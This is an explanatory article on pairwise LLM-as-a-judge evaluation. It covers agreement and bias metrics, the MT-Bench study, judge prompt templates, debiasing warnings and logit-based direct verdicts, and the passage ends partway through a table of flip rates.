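# Pairwise LLM judges: direct, reasoning-first and reference-guided prompts, and how they fail

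## What a pairwise judge does and how it is tested

A pairwise LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that reads a question and two responses, then picks the better response or declares a tie. Developers use such judges for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as writing a travel blog post or giving advice, which have no single correct form. People could compare the responses instead, but they are slow and expensive. How well a judge replaces them depends on the model and the wording of its prompt, and also on things that shouldn't matter, such as which response comes first.

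A pairwise judge can be written as a function J(q, c₁, c₂) that takes a question q and two candidate responses in a particular order, and returns a verdict of first, second or tie. The definition includes the order because a language model reads its prompt as a sequence, and nothing in its construction guarantees that J(q, c₁, c₂) and J(q, c₂, c₁) select the same candidate. The verdict can also vary between runs of the same prompt unless the developer turns sampling off.

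### Comparing two responses or scoring one

The alternative is pointwise judging, in which the model sees one response and scores it or marks it correct or incorrect. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) weighed the two methods in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for testing chatbots. They were concerned about how many comparisons pairwise judging requires. N models form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so six models make 15 pairs and fifty make 1,225, and each pair needs a verdict on every question. Judging six models on the first turn of MT-Bench takes 1,200 comparisons, or 480 single scores, and judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of comparisons. Some leaderboards, including AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, avoid this growth by comparing every model with one fixed baseline.

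Scoring responses one at a time is cheaper than comparing them in pairs, but two responses of slightly different quality often get the same score. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to change more than comparisons when the judge model is replaced, since one model may give an 8 out of 10 where another gives a 6. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports the average size of the judge's error alongside its correlation with human grades, because a judge that is uniformly too strict can correlate very well with those grades while its scores are far from them. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that the choice substantially changed how closely models and people agreed, with the best agreement on 0–5. Pairwise verdicts avoid these problems because they don't use a scale, but they don't show whether either response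 is good.

### Where the practice came from and who uses it

Pairwise judging with LLMs spread quickly in the spring of 2023. In March, Vicuna's developers announced that their open chatbot had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. In May, Dubois and colleagues released AlpacaFarm, which simulates human feedback by using LLMs in place of paid annotators to supply preferences. AlpacaEval, from the same Stanford group, used this approach to produce a public ranking. MT-Bench followed in June, along with a systematic test of how often LLM judges agree with people.

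Leaderboards are still the most visible use. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, warned that rankings from LLM judges can look very certain even when they are mostly noise. Judges are also used in training. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, lists reward modelling, where developers train one model to predict preferences and then use it to train another. Weights & Biases' *Exploring LLM-as-a-Judge* also mentions best-of-N sampling, where a model writes N answers and the judge keeps one.

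The same fault does different amounts of harm in these settings. Random errors mostly average out over a leaderboard's hundreds of questions, but a consistent preference for long answers does not. In training, the new model learns that preference. In best-of-N sampling, the user gets whichever answer the judge picked, so errors don't average out for them.

### The measures, on ten invented pairs

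Suppose a judge compares responses X and Y to each of ten questions, once with X first and once with Y first, and must choose one each time. The gold label is the choice the tester treats as correct, which here comes from a checkable answer. One person has also voted on each pair, with ties allowed. The verdict columns show the chosen response, whatever its position. The last column follows the cautious rule Zheng and colleagues used, under which a response wins only if it wins in both orders, and anything else is a tie.

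| Pair | Gold label | Person's vote | Verdict, X first | Verdict, Y first | Combined verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | X | X | X |
| 2 | X | X | X | X | X |
| 3 | X | Y | X | X | X |
| 4 | X | tie | X | Y | tie |
| 5 | X | X | X | Y | tie |
| 6 | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 7 | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 8 | Y | Y | X | Y | tie |
| 9 | Y | tie | X | X | X |
| 10 | Y | Y | Y | X | tie |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold label. The judge gets 8 of 10 pairs right (80%) with X first and 6 of 10 (60%) with Y first. Its accuracy over all twenty verdicts is 70%, and it gets 50% of the pairs right in both orders. A paper could legitimately report any of these four figures as the judge's accuracy.

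Agreement with people is the same fraction with human votes in place of gold labels. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) writes it as

agreement = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[judgeᵢ = humanᵢ],

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The combined verdict matches the person on pairs 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, which is 50%. (Pair 4 counts because both sides ended in a tie.) If the tester instead discards every pair on which either side has a tie, five pairs remain and the two sides match on four of them. Agreement is now 80%, and the judge is the same judge.

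Some matches happen by luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two raters chose independently, each at its own rates. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the general formula pₑ = Σₖ p₁ₖ p₂ₖ, which multiplies the two raters' rates of choosing each category k and adds up the products. With X first, the judge chooses X seven times in ten and the gold label is X five times in ten, so pₑ = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5, and κ = (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. Comparing the combined verdict with the person's involves three categories, X, Y and tie. The person's rates are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and the judge's are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so pₑ is 0.30 and κ is only 0.29.

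The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the preferred candidate changes with the order, and it can be computed without gold labels. Pairs 4, 5, 8 and 10 flip, so the rate is 40%. Some papers instead report consistency, the share of pairs that do not flip, which is 60% here.

A flip rate has no direction, and for that one needs a signed bias score. Soumik defines it as

b = P(judge chooses the target) − P(judge chooses the other),

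which runs from −1 to 1. For position bias the target is the candidate in first place. Over the twenty verdicts in the table the judge chose the first candidate 12 times and the second 8 times, so b = 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. Other papers use other scales. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report the distance between the first candidate's win rate and one half, which is 0.1 on the same data and has no sign.

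The flip rate can be high even when the bias score is zero. Pairs 4, 5 and 8 flipped towards whichever response came first, and pair 10 flipped towards the second. If the four flips had split evenly, the bias score would have been zero, but the flip rate would still have been 40%. Judging each pair in both orders also matters for the bias score, because each response then comes first once and its quality cancels out. Swapping the order doesn't cancel out length, because the longer response is longer in both orders. Soumik therefore built pairs in which one response is a padded version of the other, so an unbiased judge should call a tie and any preference indicates bias.

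### The MT-Bench agreement study

Zheng and colleagues reported the best-known result in this field, that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. They collected answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions from six models: the proprietary Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, plus LLaMA-13B and two models fine-tuned from it, Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-13B. Fifty-eight labellers, mostly graduate students, each judged at least 20 questions and together cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged every pair of answers in both orders. Agreement was defined as the probability that two randomly drawn judges, one of each kind, would give the same verdict on a randomly drawn question.

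They computed it in two ways. One included ties, and counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers were swapped. The other kept only votes on which both sides picked a clear winner. They did the same with a sample of about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply.

| Comparison | Ties counted | Ties dropped | Votes left after dropping |
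|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people, MT-Bench first turn | 66% | 85% | 859 of 1,343 |
| People and people, MT-Bench first turn | 63% | 81% | 479 of 721 |
| GPT-4 and people, Chatbot Arena | 64% | 87% | 1,944 of 3,066 |
| GPT-3.5 and people, Chatbot Arena | 54% | 83% | 1,567 of 3,061 |
| Claude and people, Chatbot Arena | 53% | 84% | 1,475 of 3,062 |

People usually quote the 85% and 81% figures. Random guessing would score 50% without ties and 33% with them, so some of the rise in the third column comes from an easier test. The rest comes from which votes were removed. The rounded percentages imply that GPT-4 and the labellers disagreed on roughly 457 of the 1,343 first-turn votes, and that only about 129 of those disagreements remain after the ties are removed. GPT-4 and the labellers had agreed on about a third of the removed votes.

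Dropping ties also benefits judges that are sensitive to order. When such a judge contradicts itself after a swap, the result is counted as a tie and then excluded from the sample. In the Arena rows, Claude trails GPT-4 by 11 points with ties counted and by 3 without, but the smaller gap is based on fewer than half of Claude's votes. Zheng and colleagues give a similar explanation, that GPT-4 picks a winner more often and has less position bias, while the other judges do well when they do pick one.

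Leaving ties out can be reasonable, since some pairs really are equal and a developer choosing between two models may care only about the clear cases. But the percentage should then appear with the share of votes that remain.

GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other, which is possible because individuals sometimes differ from the majority. Suppose nine people in ten prefer the same response on every question. Two people drawn at random then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random person 90% of the time. A judge can therefore exceed the human agreement rate without always picking the majority's choice, and GPT-4 probably did. On the second turn, with ties counted, its small lead disappeared. GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 67% of the time.

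The result also depends on which models are being compared. Agreement between GPT-4 and the labellers rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality. The six models in the study ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, to GPT-4 itself, so agreement on two strong models of similar quality is likely to be nearer 70%. Some of the labels were also open to change. When the researchers showed labellers GPT-4's explanation for a choice that differed from their own, the labellers found the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

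*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) still cites the MT-Bench study for the standard practice of trusting a judge that agrees with people about as much as people agree with each other, although it reports kappa alongside the raw agreement rate.

### Which figures to report

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, surveyed 24 papers on LLM judges and found that the papers almost never presented their handling of ties and invalid outputs as a deliberate choice. Their analysis concerns mainly yes-or-no labels, but it also applies to pairwise verdicts once the tester has reduced them to two outcomes. On such data, five coefficients that are often reported together (Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τb, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation) have the same value, so reporting several of them provides no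 more evidence than reporting one.

Kappa does add information about how often the judge chooses each option. It equals phi when those rates match the rates in the gold labels, and falls below phi as they move apart. In the X-first column above, phi is 0.65 and κ is 0.60 because the judge chose X seven times, while X was the gold label five times. None of these numbers shows which position the errors favor, so Rao and Callison-Burch also ask for the full table of verdicts against labels. Here it would show that both errors favored the response in first place.

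Rao and Callison-Burch distinguish three ways to treat ties: exclude them, fold them into another label, or keep them as a third category. Each estimates a different quantity. Testers who exclude ties should report coverage, the share of cases left, along with performance on those cases. For GPT-4 on MT-Bench, this would be "85% agreement at 64% coverage". Rao and Callison-Burch also warn against treating decisions that share an item as independent when computing a margin of error. MT-Bench's 3,000 votes rest on 80 questions, so a tester would do better to resample whole questions than single votes.

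Norman and colleagues' results show how much the handling of ties can change a judge's reported agreement. They tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, and every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% agreement and a κ of 0.51. Chance correction can't fully explain the gap, though they attribute it to that. Their raw figure excludes pairs that people called ties, while their kappa seems to include them. With chance agreement at one third, the value they give for MT-Bench, 85% would correspond to a κ of about 0.77. A κ of 0.51 corresponds to raw agreement of about 67%, almost exactly what GPT-4 scored in 2023 with ties counted. Including ties therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap.

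Kappa (κ) can be very low when nearly all the labels are the same, even if raters agree on almost every item. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) instead reports raw agreement and two alternative coefficients. In pairwise tests, the tester can usually prevent the problem by randomising the order of the responses. Each RewardBench pair has one chosen and one rejected response, and the standard loading code always puts the chosen one first, which makes κ zero for every judge. Norman and colleagues randomised the positions and got values from 0.62 to 0.90. When there are two outcomes and the gold labels are evenly split, chance agreement is one half whatever the judge does, so κ is twice the accuracy minus one.

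The source of the gold labels can matter more than the coefficient. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where they mark the objectively correct answer.

Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges in October 2026. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes its three parts: checking that the judge gives stable scores to the same output across repeated runs, validating those scores against human judgments with chance-corrected measures, and using several judges instead of one.

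Stability is worth checking, but it is a weak test on its own. In Norman and colleagues' data, the small model Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, yet it changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs when the candidates' order was swapped. A judge that always chose the first candidate would be perfectly stable, so an audit needs an order swap as well as repeat runs.

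Google argues that validation can make a lenient judge look accurate when most items in the test set are fine. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) gives an example. Its LLM validators chose the better of two sentences from BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, and agreed with the human majority 94 to 95% of the time, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9 to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person caught 47%. Only 5.5% of the benchmark's pairs were faulty, so missing most of them barely lowered the agreement rate. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, a separate Google guide, recommends refining the prompt on one set of human-labelled examples, then testing the judge on new inputs.

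The advice to use several judges assumes that they make different mistakes. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends discounting judges whose outputs are highly correlated, since three models that all prefer longer answers will agree even when the longer answer is worse.

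## The judge prompt, part by part

A judge's results depend on both the model and its prompt. In *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, Wei, He and colleagues (2024) define a judge as one model combined with one template, the fixed text into which a tester inserts each question and its two candidate answers. Researchers have often copied or adapted MT-Bench's default pairwise template, which contains most of the choices involved in writing a judge prompt.

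### The MT-Bench default template

The template that Zheng and colleagues wrote first assigns the model a role, which is to "act as an impartial judge" of two AI assistants' responses to a user's question. A chat model would normally answer the question itself, so this line redirects it to comparing the responses. The template then gives a decision rule, which is to choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better.

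The template then lists six criteria: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It neither defines nor ranks them, so any trade-off between, say, accuracy and creativity is up to the model. Depth and level of detail are also in tension with a later instruction to ignore length. For math and reasoning questions, Zheng and colleagues use only correctness and helpfulness.

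The model must then start its evaluation by comparing the two responses and giving a "short explanation". Three sentences against bias follow, one each on the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants, and then a general request to be objective.

The last instruction requires the model to end with its verdict as a letter in double square brackets: A or B for the better assistant, C for a tie. A program searches the reply for that string, so an explanation shouldn't be likely to contain it by accident. Weak models often failed to follow this format. Vicuna-13B produced an unreadable verdict in 22.5% to 78.8% of cases, depending on the template, often because it wrote in ordinary prose that one answer was better. Newer prompts tend to use stricter formats, such as the JSON record (a standard layout for structured data) that Soumik required, but some replies still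 can't be parsed. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges and could not parse 22% of Claude Sonnet's replies on a task of choosing between two passages. No other judge exceeded 10%.

The tie option needs some care when a tester compares the judge with people. The MT-Bench labellers read almost the same instructions as GPT-4, but theirs also included a request to use the tie button sparingly. This difference may explain some of the disagreement between GPT-4 and the labellers when ties are counted.

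The question and the two answers come after the instructions, with a line of text marking the start and end of each answer. Long answers can contain their own headings, lists and quoted dialogue, so without clear boundaries the judge could credit one assistant with the other's text. The boundary lines also label the answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and renaming the assistants in a variant of the prompt changed Claude-v1's verdicts considerably. The default template contains no sample judgments.

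### What "default" means

The default MT-Bench prompt asks for an explanation before the verdict, so it is an explain-first prompt, not a direct-verdict one. This is easy to miss in Zheng and colleagues' results, which have one column labelled "default" and another labelled "CoT", for chain of thought. The CoT prompt asks the judge to solve the problem itself before comparing the answers. Since both prompts ask for written reasoning, the comparison doesn't measure how a judge performs without it.

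Later papers use equally plain names for different baselines. Soumik's "naive" baseline asks for a verdict with reasoning, and a separate chain-of-thought prompt requires step-by-step analysis. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "standard prompting" for a prompt that forbids explanations and ties. A gain over Soumik's baseline comes from asking for more reasoning or a different kind, while the same gain over Yin and colleagues' baseline could come from allowing written reasoning at all.

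### Telling a judge to ignore a bias

The three sentences against bias are the easiest remedy in the template to add, but Zheng and colleagues tested them only indirectly. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 first-turn questions twice, then measured each judge's consistency on the 80 resulting pairs of very similar answers. A prompt variant called "short" dropped both the anti-bias sentences and the request to explain. Another, called "score", asked the judge to score both answers instead of choosing between them.

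| Judge | Default | Short | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 62.5% | 51.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 38.8% | 55.0% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 22.5% | 20.0% |

All three judges were a little less consistent with the short prompt. Out of 80 pairs, GPT-4 was consistent on two fewer, GPT-3.5 on six fewer and Claude-v1 on one fewer. Only the GPT-3.5 drop is large enough to be interesting.

The larger difficulty is that two things changed at once. Write p(w, e) for the consistency rate, where w is 1 if the prompt contains the warnings and e is 1 if it requests an explanation. The default gives p(1, 1) and the short variant gives p(0, 0). Their difference splits into two parts:

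p(1, 1) − p(0, 0) = [p(1, 1) − p(0, 1)] + [p(0, 1) − p(0, 0)].

The first bracket is the effect of the warnings in a prompt with an explanation, and the second is the effect of the explanation in a prompt without warnings. The experiment measures only their sum. GPT-4's 2.5 points could mean that neither change matters much, or that the warnings add 10 points and the explanation removes 7.5. Separating the two effects would require a third prompt with only the warnings or only the explanation.

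Consistency is also an imperfect target here. A judge that calls a tie in both orders counts as consistent, so a warning can raise consistency just by making the judge call more ties.

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to testing the warnings alone. In one, Yin and colleagues at Capital One gave three judges a prompt that named and described one bias, and compared it with their standard prompt on 500 examples per bias. For position bias, they measured how often the judge chose the same answer after the order was swapped. For length and authority bias, they measured how often the judge chose the correct answer. To test authority bias, which is a preference for answers that cite impressive sources, they used pairs in which the wrong answer included invented citations.

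| Judge | Position, standard → warned | Length, standard → warned | Authority, standard → warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4% → 85.6% | 94.0% → 95.2% | 78.8% → 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.0% → 83.9% | 95.0% → 94.4% | 71.2% → 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83.7% → 86.4% | 76.4% → 75.4% | 51.0% → 74.8% |

Only the authority warning had a clear effect. The position warning helped two judges slightly and hurt one, but none of these three changes is convincing, because with 500 pairs, differences of four or five points can arise by chance if we treat the two sets of verdicts as independent. The length warning did almost nothing, even for Gemma, which had plenty of room to improve.

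Even this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the warning. The standard prompt already told the judge to avoid "any potential bias", so the experiment compares a general warning with a specific one. The position prompt, as Yin and colleagues print it, also replaces a rule about factual correctness with rules about following instructions, helpfulness and level of detail. It also warns the judge that it is likely to favour the first response by default, which could push it too far towards the second. You can't tell from the consistency rate whether that happened to Claude.

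The large authority effect may have occurred because every pair put the citations on the wrong answer. A judge that responded to the warning by distrusting all citations would score well without judging any better. A fairer test would include pairs in which the correct answer cites a real source. The biases may also differ in how easily a judge can correct for them. A judge can discount a citation because it is visible in the text, but a judge that reads the candidates in one order can't tell what it would have chosen in the other. However, length is also visible, and the warning about length didn't help.

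Yin and colleagues got better results by adding a second pass, in which the judge criticised its first verdict for bias and then decided again. Gemma's accuracy on the length test rose from 76.4% to 91.6%, and Claude's consistency on the position test rose from 87.4% to 91.8%, but the consistency of gpt-oss-120b fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. The second pass requires extra calls to the model. On the position test, asking Claude about "any systematic bias" worked about as well as asking it about position bias specifically.

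The other experiment found a drawback that a test that measured only bias would miss. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* used five prompts that were increasingly strict about citations and source labels. The first asked for a plain preference, the second warned against rewarding citations, and the last required a tie unless the difference was substantive. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the slightly worse answer that had citations in 50.5% of close pairs. Stricter prompts reduced this to zero. On pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the judges stayed at least 93% accurate.

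The stricter prompts made judgments worse on pairs between those extremes. In another set of 100 pairs, both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the cited one left out a step of the supporting argument. Two annotators independently preferred the more complete answer in 91 pairs. As the prompts got stricter, the judges called more of these pairs ties, in some cases before the strictest prompt. A developer who tested such a prompt only on equivalent answers and obvious errors would have missed this problem.

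The later prompts in that series changed the criteria and the tie rule as well as the warning, so the loss isn't due to the warning alone. But the MT-Bench template also combines anti-bias lines with a tie option, so anyone who adds a warning to it should check whether ties increase. The same study tried removing the cue instead of telling the judge to ignore it. One model call rewrote both candidates without their citation display, and a second compared the rewritten versions. This restored the correct choice in 96.5% to 100% of the pairs with a real difference in quality.

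These results give little support for using the original three sentences to reduce position or length bias, and no experiment here isolates the sentence about names. The sentences have remained in use anyway. Two of the published templates that Wei and colleagues reprint contain close copies, and the 2025 training prompt for J1, a family of judges trained to reason before the verdict, repeats them almost word for word. They add little to the length of a prompt, but a developer who relies on them still has to measure the bias.

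### Two scores in place of a choice

In the "score" variant, the judge still reads both candidates in one prompt but gives each a number, and the higher number wins. This made GPT-3.5 consistent on seven more of the 80 pairs, but GPT-4 on eleven fewer and Claude-v1 on three fewer. The share of pairs on which GPT-4 favoured the first answer rose from 30.0% to 46.2%. Zheng and colleagues concluded only that prompts affect different models differently, and it would be hard to conclude more from three judges from 2023.

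A prompt can also request both scores and a choice. Soumik's rubric prompt has the judge score five criteria from 1 to 5 and then state a verdict in a separate field. Soumik recorded the stated verdict and did not add up the scores, so a judge could give one candidate the higher total and choose the other. A developer who uses this format has to decide in advance whether the scores or the stated verdict will determine the result.

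### Two-turn conversations

Every MT-Bench question has a follow-up, so judging the second turn requires both questions and all four answers. Zheng and colleagues first put the two turns in separate prompts, but GPT-4 had trouble finding the earlier answer that a follow-up referred to.

In the paper's example, the user asked for five artworks that could become interactive experiences for children, and then for a concrete plan for "your second example". Assistant A's second example was Salvador Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*, and it correctly wrote a plan for that painting. GPT-4 judged both assistants as if the second example were the *Mona Lisa*, which was the second example only in Assistant B's earlier answer. It marked A down for planning the wrong artwork and chose B.

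Zheng and colleagues adopted a layout that puts both full conversations in one prompt, first A's, between a start and an end marker, and then B's. The first question appears twice, but each follow-up now comes directly after the answer it refers to. They report that this greatly reduced the confusion, but they don't give a rate. They also say that the prompt tells the judge to focus on the second question, although the pairwise version in their appendix lacks that instruction. Without it, a judge could reasonably base its verdict on the first turn.

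### How far results move with the template

Wei and colleagues made the first broad comparison of published templates. They collected eight for summarisation and ten for helpfulness from papers published in 2023 and 2024, and ran each with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 pairs per task. They removed the tie option from every template because the human labels contained no ties.

They counted a judge as right on a pair only if it chose the human-preferred response in both orders. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first response would score zero. Several combinations of model and template scored below 20%, which suggests severe position bias more than poor judgment of quality. No combination reached 70%. Changing the template could also reverse a model's bias from one position to the other. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored higher than GPT-3.5-turbo with every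 template.

These templates differ in their criteria, their output format and whether they ask for reasoning, and the study can't show which of these caused the differences. Bellibatlu and colleagues asked a narrower question in 2026. They wrote pairs of instructions that request the same decision in different words, and applied them to 880 items across four tasks. Since a judge can also change its answer when it sees the identical prompt again, they ran each wording twice and computed

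cost of rewording = agreement between repeats − agreement between wordings.

When Gemini 3.7 Flash chose between two MT-Bench responses, it gave the same answer on 98.8% of repeats and on 96.9% of comparisons between prompt wordings, so changing the wording lowered agreement by 1.9 percentage points.

Among judges whose repeated answers agreed at least 90% of the time, rewording caused an average drop of 4.5 points on that preference task, 3.4 on the choice between two passages, and 5.7 on yes-or-no questions about facts. The drop was 18.1 points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, but only 7.4 after the researchers merged the ratings into high and low, so most of the extra instability came from the number of ratings on the scale. This is some evidence for pairwise judging over scoring.

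The average loss from rewording conceals large differences between judges. On the preference task, Llama 4 Scout lost 13.1 points and Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.4. Bellibatlu and colleagues had set two points as the smallest loss that matters. After allowing for the similarity of models from the same vendor, they couldn't establish that the average loss on either pairwise task exceeded two points. They tested no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the paired instructions are equivalent.

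Newer models may explain part of the contrast with Wei and colleagues' results, and the two studies measure different things, since a judge can change its verdict on some pairs and keep the same accuracy. But the most likely explanation is that changing what a prompt asks for matters more than rewording the same request. A developer has more to gain from testing the criteria, the output format and the tie rule than from refining the wording.

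*JudgeSense* has withdrawn an early finding, which Soumik cites, that most judges almost always answered "A" in pairwise tasks. In the first version of the benchmark, the correct candidate always came first, so a perfect judge would also have answered "A" every time. After the researchers rebuilt it with every pair in both orders, the median judge chose "A" about half the time.

Individual verdicts can be unstable even when average losses are small. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite work by Yagubyan, who repeated each evaluation fifty times and found that switching between equivalent templates changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. That study covered only two judges from one provider.

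The way a prompt is sent to the model also affects how consistent its verdicts are. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through direct calls and through an agent harness, software that wraps the model and here sent it items in batches of fifty. On the preference task, agreement between repeats fell from 96.5% with direct calls to 88.1% in the harness. The measured effect of rewording shrank from 8.1 points to 1.2, but only because the verdicts already changed so often between repeats. They recommend measuring a judge again in the system where it will run.

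## Direct verdicts: asking for the choice at once

The shortest pairwise prompt asks only for the choice. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of whether judges favour some languages over others, uses a typical one that asks for "ONLY the number 1 or 2" and forbids any explanation. A model that follows this instruction writes a single token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. An explanation can take hundreds of tokens, so direct verdicts are much cheaper and faster.

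### Parsing the reply or reading the logits

A developer can get a direct verdict in two ways. The first is to let the model write its reply and have a program find the verdict in the text. The second is to read the logits of the two verdict tokens, such as A and B, at the first position of the reply, without having the model write anything. A logit is the score a language model gives each token in its vocabulary before producing the next one, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to be produced.

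Let z₁ be the logit of the token that stands for the first candidate, and z₂ the logit of the token for the second. The judge's probability of preferring the first candidate is

P(first) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(z₂ − z₁)).

The probability of a verdict depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The table shows invented logits for one pair, responses X and Y, in both orders. A stands for whichever response comes first.

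| Order | Logit of A | Logit of B | Gap | P(first) | Probability of preferring X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X first | 21.0 | 19.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Y first | 20.6 | 20.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If the developer keeps only the likelier token, the judge chooses X in the first order and Y in the second, and the pair counts as a flip. The probabilities also show that the judge favoured X fairly strongly in the first order and Y only weakly in the second. Across the two orders, the average probability of X is 0.61.

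The two gaps, d₁ and d₂, can also be used to roughly separate the effect of position from that of content. The pull towards first place is b = (d₁ + d₂)/2 = 0.95, and the pull towards X is q = (d₁ − d₂)/2 = 0.55. The pair flips whenever |b| > |q|, so a judge with a constant position bias will flip mostly on pairs where it finds little difference between the responses.

### AlpacaEval 2.0

The best-known benchmark that reads probabilities in this way is AlpacaEval 2.0. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) released the original *AlpacaEval*, and the second version followed in January 2024. It has 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's response with a fixed response that GPT-4 Turbo itself wrote. The software puts the two in random order, asks for a single token, and converts the token probabilities into pᵢ, the judge's probability of preferring the tested model on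 instruction i. The win rate is the average:

win rate = (100/805) Σᵢ pᵢ.

Li and colleagues report that a full run costs under $10 and takes under three minutes. Some of the saving came from the judge model, which cost about half as much as the GPT-4 judge in the first version. The software also doesn't have to find the verdict in a written explanation, which avoids the parsing errors that occurred with weaker judges on MT-Bench.

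Graded preferences also make the win rate more informative. If a judge gives the tested model a 0.55 probability of winning on every instruction, counting choices produces a win rate of 100%, while averaging the probabilities produces 55%. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that averaging over the verdict distribution is usually more accurate than taking the most likely verdict. To their surprise, Li and colleagues found that the single-token output and the graded preferences also reduced the judge's preference for long answers. Enough of that preference remained that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) added a statistical correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*.

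AlpacaEval judges each pair in only one order. Randomising that order stops position bias from favouring either model on average, but the bias still pulls win rates towards 50%. A judge that always preferred the first response would give every model a win rate of about 50%.

Researchers still report AlpacaEval 2.0 results, for example in *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training models from preferences, but they don't always get the verdict in the same way. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), a paper on making models safer, uses AlpacaEval's instructions with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The judge writes a short JSON record and may call a tie, which counts as half a win. This is still a direct verdict, because the judge fills in the winner field before the reason field.

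### When the first token isn't a verdict

The formula for P(first) always returns a number, even when the model's most likely next token is neither A nor B. Suppose that in the first row of the table above, the token "Let" (as in "Let's compare") had a logit of 24. Among these three tokens, "Let" would have about 94% of the probability, A about 5% and B about 1%. The formula would still give 0.82, because it uses only the logits of A and B.

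*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) described this problem for exam questions. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the most likely first token from Llama-3.1-8B was a valid option letter only 9.5% of the time. Even a valid letter can mislead, because an "A" may be the first word of a sentence such as "A possible answer could be C".

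Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured how this affects tests of position bias. They used five open-weight judges with 8 billion parameters or fewer: three sizes of Qwen3 with thinking mode turned off, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The judges compared 620 pairs of responses to technical questions from JudgeBench and 419 pairs for short instruction-following tasks from LLMBar. They saw every pair in both orders, and the prompt ended by asking for exactly one character.

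The researchers obtained each verdict in two ways. The forced reading took whichever verdict token had the higher logit at the first position. For the written verdict, the judge could write up to 500 tokens, and a program searched the text for phrases such as "the answer is X". If it found none, the judge tried again with a limit of 1,500 tokens. The researchers counted a judge as leading with a verdict on a pair if its most likely first token, out of its whole vocabulary, was a verdict token in both orders of the two answers.

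| Judge | Benchmark | Verdict tokens | Led with a verdict | Flip rate, forced | Flip rate, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | LLMBar | X/Y | 100% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 99.8% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | JudgeBench | X/Y | 97.1% | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 88.5% | 65.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | 1/2 | 67.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% |
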